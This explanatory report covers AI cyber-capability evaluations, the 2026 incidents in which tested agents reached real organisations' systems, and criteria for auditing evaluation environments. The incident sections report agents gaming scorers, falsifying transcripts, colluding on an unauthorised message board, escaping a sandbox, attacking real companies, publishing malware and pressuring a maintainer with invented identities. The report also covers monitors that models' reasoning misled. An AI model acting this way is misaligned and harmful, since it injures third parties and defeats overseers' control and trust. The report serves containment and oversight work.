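# Independent audit of AI evaluation environments, and legal limits on the operational use of offensive techniques from safety testing

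## What cyber evaluations are and what they produce

A cyber evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release. Specialist contractors also run them, as do government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The model usually works as an agent, meaning it uses software tools and carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

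In 2026, agents in several of these tests reached real organisations' systems, and other tests produced working attacks on widely used software. There are now demands for outsiders to inspect the evaluation environment, meaning the machines, network, credentials, task instructions, monitoring and logs that a test runs on. There are also demands for the law to limit what may leave that environment, and in particular the use of attack methods from safety testing in real operations, whether by a state, a company or a contractor.

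### How a test runs

The simplest format is the capture-the-flag exercise, which comes from human hacking competitions. The evaluators hide a short secret text, the "flag", in a system with a weakness, and the agent must exploit the weakness to read it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares attacking and defending agents by cost, describes a typical arrangement. Its attack tests use Cybench, a set of 39 challenges in fields such as cryptography, web security and forensics, taken from four competitions. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated machine or network meant to keep it away from other systems. It has tools for typing commands, running Python programs and submitting an answer. A program compares the answer with the flag, and the agent has three attempts. The researchers run each challenge three times and average the results.

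In the *CyberBinGym* (2026) benchmark, the agent receives a flawed program and its repaired version and tries to build an exploit, code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause an effect. The environment is divided into separate compartments. Two hold the agent's analysis tools. Another, the "victim", runs the flawed program and stores the flag. The last is a proxy, the only compartment with an outside connection, which restricts what traffic may pass. The agent can reach both the victim and the proxy. If it can run commands on the victim, it can read the flag and submit it.

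A correct flag alone does not determine the score. *CyberBinGym* also checks the transcript, the step-by-step record of what the agent did, because an agent can get the flag in a way the test did not intend. This is a common problem. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Capture-the-flag exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion may take dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether an agent can carry out such an attack, evaluators build simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it has about 20 machines in four subnetworks, and the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators count the steps an agent completes, so the results include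 partial progress.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, became the first to finish this range in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reports that Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director, contrasted the result with a model answering a question about hacking. "It was a system that hacked," he told a London conference. By July the strongest models were finishing the range in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

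The range is an easier target than most real networks. It has no human defenders or defensive software, an agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm, and the builders included a path to the end. UK AISI and CAISI therefore treat a full solution as evidence that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in, but it doesn't show whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

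Some evaluators have moved from simulations to real products. In its FrontierCyber suite, Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, gives the agent current off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal that testers can verify it has reached. The testers do not plant a flaw or specify a route to the goal. Some challenges involve exploiting a known vulnerability in a realistic configuration, while others require the agent to discover a new one.

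### Why testers switch safeguards off

Developers protect commercial models in two ways. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they add separate filters that monitor inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, classes the first kind of protection as model-level and the second as system-level.

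A safeguards-off configuration is a model running without the filters that block harmful cyber requests in the public version, though its trained refusals may well remain. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared a Chinese model with American ones, CAISI disabled the system-level safeguards on the leading American models but left the model-level safeguards active in every model. Scores from such a test may understate what a model could do if someone also removed its trained refusals.

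Testers want to know the model's maximum ability, and they can't learn it from a blocked request. That ability matters because protections sometimes fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Filters outside the model may catch some of the rest. But how much damage a successful trick could do depends on what the model can do, and only a test without the filters can measure that.

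Tests with the safeguards on are meant to show what a member of the public could obtain. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers test models before applying any safety measures, after applying them, and as close to release as possible. Testing without safeguards is therefore an ordinary part of assessing a model and is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

Internet access is harder to justify. AISI left it on in a July 2026 test because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agent needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* calls these configuration choices common practice in frontier AI evaluations. But an open connection removes a barrier between the agent and other people's computers, so containment depends more on how the agent behaves and how quickly somebody notices a problem. After agents in that test acted against real people and organisations, AISI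 said it would no longer grant internet access by default and that staff would have to justify each decision to allow it. It added that all its other evaluations already use fine-grained network controls, which suggests that evaluators can measure a good deal of a model's ability without an open connection.

### Who runs the tests and what depends on the results

Developers have the most immediate use for the results. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have each published a framework that names cyber attacks as a key risk. Most of these frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must assess the model further or protect it better. Two common concerns are whether a model would significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it could carry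 out a whole attack without human help. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of "significantly" here. No single test is conclusive either, so companies must judge from several kinds of evidence.

That judgement can affect a model's development, release and security, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded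 that Astra had met the threshold. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to open its most advanced cyber functions at first only to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's safety overview of the launch, it also tightened its internal security with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of agents' full transcripts.

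Contractors supply developers with specialist skill and a second opinion. Irregular tested Astra in co-operation with OpenAI, for example, and published its own assessment.

Government institutes test for a wider audience. AISI, founded in 2023, says it studied more than 30 advanced systems in roughly its first two years. The UK government has said that the institute's findings inform policy and its regular dealings with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. Findings and scores can be shared without the exploits behind them, but the institute's discussions with national security bodies are one reason to ask what else those bodies might receive. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also evaluates foreign models and publishes how they compare with American ones.

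### What remains after a test

A published result is usually a percentage or a chart. The evaluator may be left with a good deal more:

- scores, which show how often the model succeeded and how far it got;
- transcripts, which can contain the full method of a successful attack;
- vulnerabilities, including "zero-days", flaws unknown to those who could fix them;
- exploits that put those vulnerabilities to use;
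- agent set-ups, meaning the instructions, tools and supporting software that draw the best performance from a model; and
- access to a model without its public restrictions.

A flaw in a real product is much more useful to an attacker than a vulnerability that a tester planted in a practice network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several zero-days during testing, including flaws in a widely deployed database system, a component of a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. The model also built exploits for the database and the browser component that let it run its own code, although the testers had switched off one of the browser's normal protections. Irregular says it is disclosing all the vulnerabilities to the relevant parties and has withheld the technical details. Until users install a fix, anyone who holds such an exploit has a means of attacking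 systems in use.

Testers can obtain zero-days without looking for them. ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 publicly known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, the possibility that a model has seen the test material in training, so it assembled 20 newer vulnerabilities and tested again. OpenAI reports that during this second evaluation, the model discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. The company says it is disclosing both to the software's maintainers.

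An agent set-up is less obviously dangerous than an exploit, but it can greatly affect what a model achieves. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that testing a model with a simple set-up and a tight limit on the text it may process understates its ability. Access to an unrestricted model stays useful longer than any single exploit because its holder can keep looking for new flaws. For commercial models, this access may be just a permission on an account. CAISI, for instance, used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services rather than running its own copies.

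These by-products are likely to become more sensitive as models improve. When old benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models, evaluators build more realistic ones. AISI has said it will add active defences to its ranges and track how AI-enabled searches for vulnerabilities perform on real systems. More realistic tests give more informative scores, but they are also more likely to produce something that works outside the test.

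In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the same set. Success on challenges rated "Hard" rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI reported complete attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, but human experts led those assessments, so the two results do not measure quite the same thing. The rise in scores fits a longer trend. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models did substantially better than the trend, although the estimate for long tasks rests on only six examples.

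Calls for inspection and calls for limits therefore concern the same test environment. To check whether an agent stayed inside its sandbox, an inspector has to examine the network, logs and transcripts, which may contain undisclosed vulnerabilities and exploits for them. Each additional inspector is one more person who could pass that material on. If evaluators withhold it, outsiders have to take their word that the test was contained.

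## The 2026 incidents in which evaluations reached real systems

A containment failure occurs when a tested model affects systems or people outside the test. In 2026, containment failed in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, in environments that Irregular built for tests of four developers' models, and in a test at AISI. Most public information about these events comes from the organisations responsible for the tests, some of which have since corrected their first accounts.

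Containment can fail in three ways. In an escape, the agent gets past a barrier that should have held it. In a misconfiguration, the barrier is missing, but the testers think it is there. In the third, the testers leave a connection open on purpose, and the agent uses it in ways they did not authorise.

### OpenAI's evaluation and Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software. As OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July, it was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype with safeguards turned off. The agents had no direct internet access and could only install software packages, which they requested through an internal service. They found a zero-day in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they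 reached a machine with an internet connection. From there they entered Hugging Face's systems using stolen credentials and more zero-days.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand transcripts.

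OpenAI began the experiments on 8 July and launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and mostly the agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. That evening one of them set up the board on the package service. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

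On 10 July an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found on the public internet. After another breakthrough early the next day, the agents obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they could run their own code there. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join the attack, bringing the total to about 700. The attack slowed on 12 July, when many of the runs had ended and the agents had not found what they were looking for through the intrusion.

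OpenAI first said the agents were trying to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their "peers".

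These counts are estimates from reconstructed data, and the agents had experimented with altering the record. The investigators found falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the falsifications they saw were small and so hardly change the overall picture.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and was the first to disclose it publicly, in the week before OpenAI's announcement. It attributed the activity to an AI agent, and OpenAI then established that the agents were its own. OpenAI says its security team also discovered the unusual activity internally, but its July account gives no date. By the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face was already containing the damage and reconstructing the attack. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the weeks before the breach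 could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of the production "workers" that serve Hugging Face's datasets and had entered four accounts on other companies' services, according to Tom's Guide's summary of OpenAI's technical report. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two.

### Irregular's environments

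After OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records, Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs under review had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All six involved an environment that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew the machines were online.

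The models mostly got in by basic means, such as weak passwords. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and entered a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry of Python packages, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

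On 9 September Anthropic corrected this account. Its July search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after it was unable to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs. It also meant that one of Irregular's environments had been open to the internet about six months before anyone noticed the problem. Anthropic also added details about the earlier cases, including that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

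Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, although Claude may be an imperfect reviewer of its own transcripts. In separate tests, one of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

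Other developers had used the same contractor, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had told it of a case on 29 July. An OpenAI model had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had not identified any effect beyond the site's own data.

Meta confirmed a similar case the next day. One of its models had exploited a flaw in a third-party service and changed another company's internal systems. Tom's Guide notes that Meta has neither named the company nor explained what the model changed.

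Google's case became public last. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Google confirmed on 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regards all four developers' cases as the same issue and had informed the developers in late July.

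Irregular published its own findings in August, before Google's case was public. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, in which the model plays an assistant to a malicious employee. An engineer had chosen a fictional company name that matched a real domain. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps, but it missed this one because the domain was not widely known. Because the environment was online, the models attacked the real site in a few runs. These attacks usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot among the attacks that the models were supposed to carry out. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

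The postmortem uses words such as "a handful" instead of giving the number of simulations, so readers cannot turn this rate into a number of incidents. On 7 August, Martin (2026) had already reported, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected other clients. Google's later confirmation showed that it had.

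The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected to Irregular's claim that the cases were "not materially separate incidents". "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. Anthropic's account supports his objection. Its three July incidents each took place in a different fictional scenario, and only one involved the name that Irregular's postmortem discusses at length, so an unlucky choice of name does not explain all of the cases, although an open internet connection may well do so. Woodward also complained that an outside reader could not check anything in the postmortem.

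On 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference in London that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended" for these tests. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that Lahav blamed human error and time pressure, and that he has disclosed few technical details. Time pressure is plausible, since the August postmortem gives the usual turnaround for a set of tests as 48 to 72 hours, but it does not explain how an environment could stay open from one round of testing to the next.

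### AISI's open connection

AISI had deliberately left its agents' internet connection open. Between 25 and 28 July, it compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent other real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

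OpenAI describes the two actions by its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as attempts to find another way into the practice network. The model used a credential that the other developer's agent had left in public view and opened accounts with outside services. It also made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for the practice network, but the setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

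On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all runs within an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on a vigilant person rather than a technical barrier.

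### The cases compared

| Test and operator | Cause | Detection | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test, 8–13 July | Escape through a zero-day in a permitted service | Hugging Face detected the intrusion by mid-July; OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity | Code run on 41 Hugging Face production workers; access to four accounts on other services |
| Anthropic models in Irregular's environments, from January | Isolation missing by mistake | Anthropic's transcript searches in July and August | Four incidents, with stolen credentials, access to user data, deleted records and malicious software on 15 systems |
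| OpenAI models in Irregular's environment | Isolation missing by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Intrusion into one real website |
| Meta model in Irregular's environment | Isolation missing by mistake | Irregular told the developers in late July | Unspecified changes to another company's internal systems |
| Google model in Irregular's environment, May | Isolation missing by mistake | Irregular told the developers in late July | Intrusions into three companies' systems |
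| AISI's range comparison, 25–28 July | Internet access left open on purpose | AISI's security monitoring on 28 July | None found; the attempts to spread malicious code failed |

Only OpenAI's internal test involved a sandbox escape. The sandbox worked as designed until the agents found a previously unknown flaw in it. Irregular's environments had no barrier between the models and the internet. AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of it. The agents reached GitHub over a connection that AISI had given them.

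Press reports have often ignored this distinction. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*, described the Anthropic cases as models breaking free of a sandbox. That description implies a level of skill. OpenAI's agents discovered and used zero-days, whereas several of the models in Irregular's environments got in with passwords they had guessed or found. The level of skill indicates little about harm, however. Opus 4.7 deleted records from one site, and its easy access did not lessen the damage.

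### Cases that came to light in the autumn

Later disclosures show that agents also reached real systems outside cyber evaluations. OpenAI has been reviewing how its agents used the internet during training and testing, and had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. The Associated Press lists several cases. In June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal that held aggregate health statistics but no personal information. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam.

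Another case began on 20 October, when about 40 agents started probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a mathematics benchmark. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a BleepingComputer report of 16 November, the company Trajectory Labs was running the agents on Google's Gemini 4 Argon and had told them to obtain the answers to problems that did not exist, and never to give up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and reconnected to the real one. This account is second-hand, and Epoch AI could not confirm which model was involved. If the account is accurate, the agents had open access at first, and the case became closer to an escape when they reconnected after the researchers tried to close that access.

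A misconfiguration can also distort a test without affecting anyone outside it. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. The designers had intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected internal systems, but an error in the range's router let them skip that step. The error made the range easier than it should have been, but it was not a containment failure because it lay inside the simulated network. AISI disclosed the error along with the scores.

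### Whether the fault lay in the models or the set-up

Irregular blames the set-up and thinks the incidents show nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could have exploited the poorly protected site. Constantin largely agrees, arguing that a model that attacks what it believes is a practice target is doing what the exercise required. On this view, the main problem is how AI companies supervise their suppliers.

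Anthropic initially took a similar view. On 30 July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, blaming the testing arrangements more than the model's dispositions. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described both an operational security failure and two alignment problems. In September it named the alignment problems as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

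In its tests, the company had restarted the models at different points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked real systems only because it took them for a simulation, the clearer signs should have stopped it. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were also much more likely to recognise a real system.

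Opus 4.7 had realised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked far less often. The research model carried on attacking in most of the repeated runs, so its decision to stop in the original run, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign, may have been luck.

This is fairly strong evidence that the models contributed, and it is more credible because Anthropic was revising an explanation that had favoured its own product. It is weaker evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. In a simulated replication of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the replication.

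AISI's test offers another comparison, because seven models worked under broadly the same conditions. Its figures imply that Mythos 5 acted outside the rules in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Differences that large are hard to attribute to the internet connection, which was open to all of them. The nine runs were not independent, though, since some agents picked up where earlier ones had left off. Anthropic's review of the incident, which the Associated Press dates to 23 October, found Mythos 5 "very difficult to shift" from the attack once it had begun, even when told that it was dealing with real developers.

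Parts of the set-up other than the network may also have contributed. Many of the OpenAI agents on the message board had impossible tasks. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules, and Opus 4.7 turned to the real company after it had trouble reaching the simulated one. An agent that has no legitimate way to succeed has more reason to try an illegitimate one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

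The wording of the prompts may also have mattered. Anthropic's prompts incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access, and did not tell them to stay off the internet. The company now asks its testing partners to phrase such limits as instructions, so that they still apply even if the description of the environment is wrong. AISI's prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it gave no rules for using the internet.

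Working isolation would have prevented most of these cases, whatever the models were inclined to do. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and the same is true of the other tests at Irregular. Without an internet connection, AISI's agents could not have contacted anyone on GitHub. In OpenAI's case, the agents did start offline, and a model less willing to attack other people's systems might have prevented the incident. No developer can yet promise such a model, as the 30% figure for Anthropic's newer models suggests. AISI has concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

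## What an audit of an evaluation environment examines

An environment audit is an outside examination of whether an evaluation environment has the containment, monitoring and records that its operator claims. Someone has to check the containment itself if it should not depend on the model's choices. The auditor examines the machines, the network and the procedures around them. A model evaluation separately measures how well the model can hack.

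Containment and the validity of the score are easy to confuse because a badly contained test can still produce a respectable score. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by Frontier Security, a US testing firm. The firm had blocked most of the internet but left a few sites open, including GitHub, so that the machines could maintain their software packages. The model copied the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answers. The score therefore no longer measured hacking ability, although containment had not failed, since the model harmed nobody outside the test. An auditor reviewing the list of permitted sites would have had reason to ask about GitHub.

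A general security certificate is too broad for this purpose, because it may show that an organisation manages its staff accounts and equipment sensibly but need not cover the settings of one test. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, reviews the main frameworks for AI security and finds almost nothing that grades the containment of a single sandbox. For example, the five security levels that the research organisation RAND defines for AI laboratories concern the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company could guard its weights well and still run a test on a machine left connected by mistake.

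An auditor must look for weaknesses that may not have caused any harm yet, whereas an incident investigation, such as the one Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI, works backwards from a known event.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff, could audit evaluation environments as part of their job. But their access normally doesn't extend beyond the company's own systems, so an embedded evaluator at Anthropic might never have seen the machines at Irregular.

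### Where the criteria come from

An auditor has to assemble the criteria from guidance for the people who run the tests, some of it written before the 2026 incidents. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a protocol that classifies isolation by the tools the model may use, the barrier between the sandbox and its host machine, and the network connections available. AISI has helped CAISI, METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, adopt its sandboxing software, so these categories should be familiar to several organisations an auditor would visit.

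On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in AI training and evaluation. The document uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order directed federal agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Australia published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It covers tests where the agent has access to tools, credentials or networks, or where the testers have reduced the model's safeguards.

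On 4 August OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing. It listed the matters it would settle with its partners: the scope of a test, requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, isolation, credentials, monitoring, the conditions for stopping, and notification after an incident. The list is close to an audit checklist, but the announcement did not set a standard for any item. OpenAI also said that Irregular was preparing a white paper on containment.

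Industry standards have so far focused on the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* aims to develop shared threat models, evaluations, safeguards and capability thresholds. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, has expanded the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard into its own principles for transparent and honest model assessment. An assessment can meet such principles even if it runs on a machine with an internet connection that nobody has noticed.

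### The network and the services it permits

The auditor first identifies every route by which an agent could reach something outside the sandbox. The US practices call for a strict allowlist, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The network blocks every destination except those the operator has named, and traffic to those should pass through a monitored gateway.

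METR has built a similar rule into Hawk, its software for running evaluations. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, a sandbox starts without internet access, and at the "strict" level only the settings for the whole set of tests can grant it. If a task is configured to use a connection that those settings do not allow, Hawk does not run it. This protects against a task author opening a connection without telling anyone.

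The auditor can't rely on a run's label. A run labelled "strict" can still reach the whole internet if its settings allow every address, and at METR's "standard" level each task sets its own network access. METR also warns that some of its guarantees don't automatically carry over between sandbox providers, so users need to verify the isolation before relying on it. The auditor should therefore read the settings in force during the run and then try to connect from inside the sandbox to a harmless outside address. If the connection succeeds, the environment is online, even if its documentation says otherwise.

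Several AI companies offer tools, such as web search, that run on the companies' own servers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. METR advises its users to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access, and to leave these tools off in high-risk tests unless the test is about them.

Every permitted service is a possible way out of the evaluation environment, as the package service was for OpenAI's agents. So the auditor has to ask what each service is for, which requests it accepts and what other machines it can reach. If the service is on the same network as the company's research systems, a flaw in it exposes those systems as well as the test.

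The barrier between the sandbox and its host machine needs the same attention. Ordinary software containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and code that takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. METR's strict level normally adds another barrier in front of the kernel, but METR's hardened systems cannot support tasks that need a graphics processor. Testers can run these tasks only without the extra barrier, and METR suggests compensating with measures such as closer monitoring or dedicated machines. An auditor should look for such exceptions, because they will not appear in the general description of the environment.

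Auditors could grade what they find on a scale recommended in TechRadar. The scale comes from a classification of agent sandboxes published in March 2026 and still under review. A restriction scores 0 if nothing enforces it, 1 if the agent's program can ignore it, and 2 if software enforces it but an operator could change the settings. It scores 3 if the kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it once it is in place, and 4 if the separation is structural. A score is more informative than the word "isolated", which both Anthropic and Irregular would have used for machines that were online.

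### Credentials

An agent with a password or access token can do whatever that credential permits, so the auditor needs a list of every credential in the environment, with its permissions and expiry date. The Australian guidance recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that the operator can revoke quickly. The auditor can revoke one and check that it stops working.

Under the US practices, operators should also use infrastructure only once where possible. This matters for credentials because agents can leave behind accounts that later agents reuse, as happened in AISI's test. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), operators should also identify and restrict the ways an agent's activity could persist under these practices, for example through code that restarts itself. An auditor could inspect a machine between runs to see whether anything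 remains from the earlier run.

This check covers only credentials the evaluator knows about. In several of the 2026 cases, the agents found or guessed credentials for systems unrelated to the test. The evaluator can't revoke credentials it doesn't know about, so it has to rely on the network controls to guard against their use.

### The instructions and the task

The auditor next compares what the agent was told with what is true. If the agent was told it has no internet connection, the connection test will show whether that is right. If the prompt names a fictional company, the auditor can check whether a real organisation uses the name or the domain. The prompt should also state what the agent may do with any outside access. AISI's prompt did not. AISI says such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave acceptably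 without being told.

Clear instructions are worth having because the 2026 tests suggest they influence some models, but they are not a form of containment. The Australian guidance cautions against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards, and an auditor should not accept a well-written prompt to make up for a weak network barrier.

An audit also needs to check that the agent can solve the task as intended. This matters for safety as well as test quality, because impossible tasks preceded the attack on Hugging Face and some of the misconduct in AISI's test. AISI now makes additional checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. The most convincing evidence would be a complete solution by a person or a script in the same environment the agent will use. A solution that worked on an earlier version is weak evidence if somebody has since changed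 a router or a password.

Researchers sometimes set impossible tasks on purpose to see whether a model will cheat. An audit need not rule this out, but the evaluator should record the decision in advance and tighten containment, because an impossible task encourages the agent to look for workarounds.

### Monitoring and the authority to stop

An evaluator may have excellent security monitoring and still not monitor the test itself, as happened at AISI. The institute has since introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside an evaluation's scope.

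To judge whether monitoring works, an auditor could arrange a harmless breach and measure how long staff take to notice it. The US practices include a related technique, the canary, which is a marker that the operator places where an agent should never reach, so that any contact with it reveals a breach. The practices also recommend that people and AI systems try to defeat the monitors before anyone depends on them. Only authorised people or systems should run such an exercise. A capable model that tests a sandbox also needs containment, and the agencies advise using AI systems for the exercise only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

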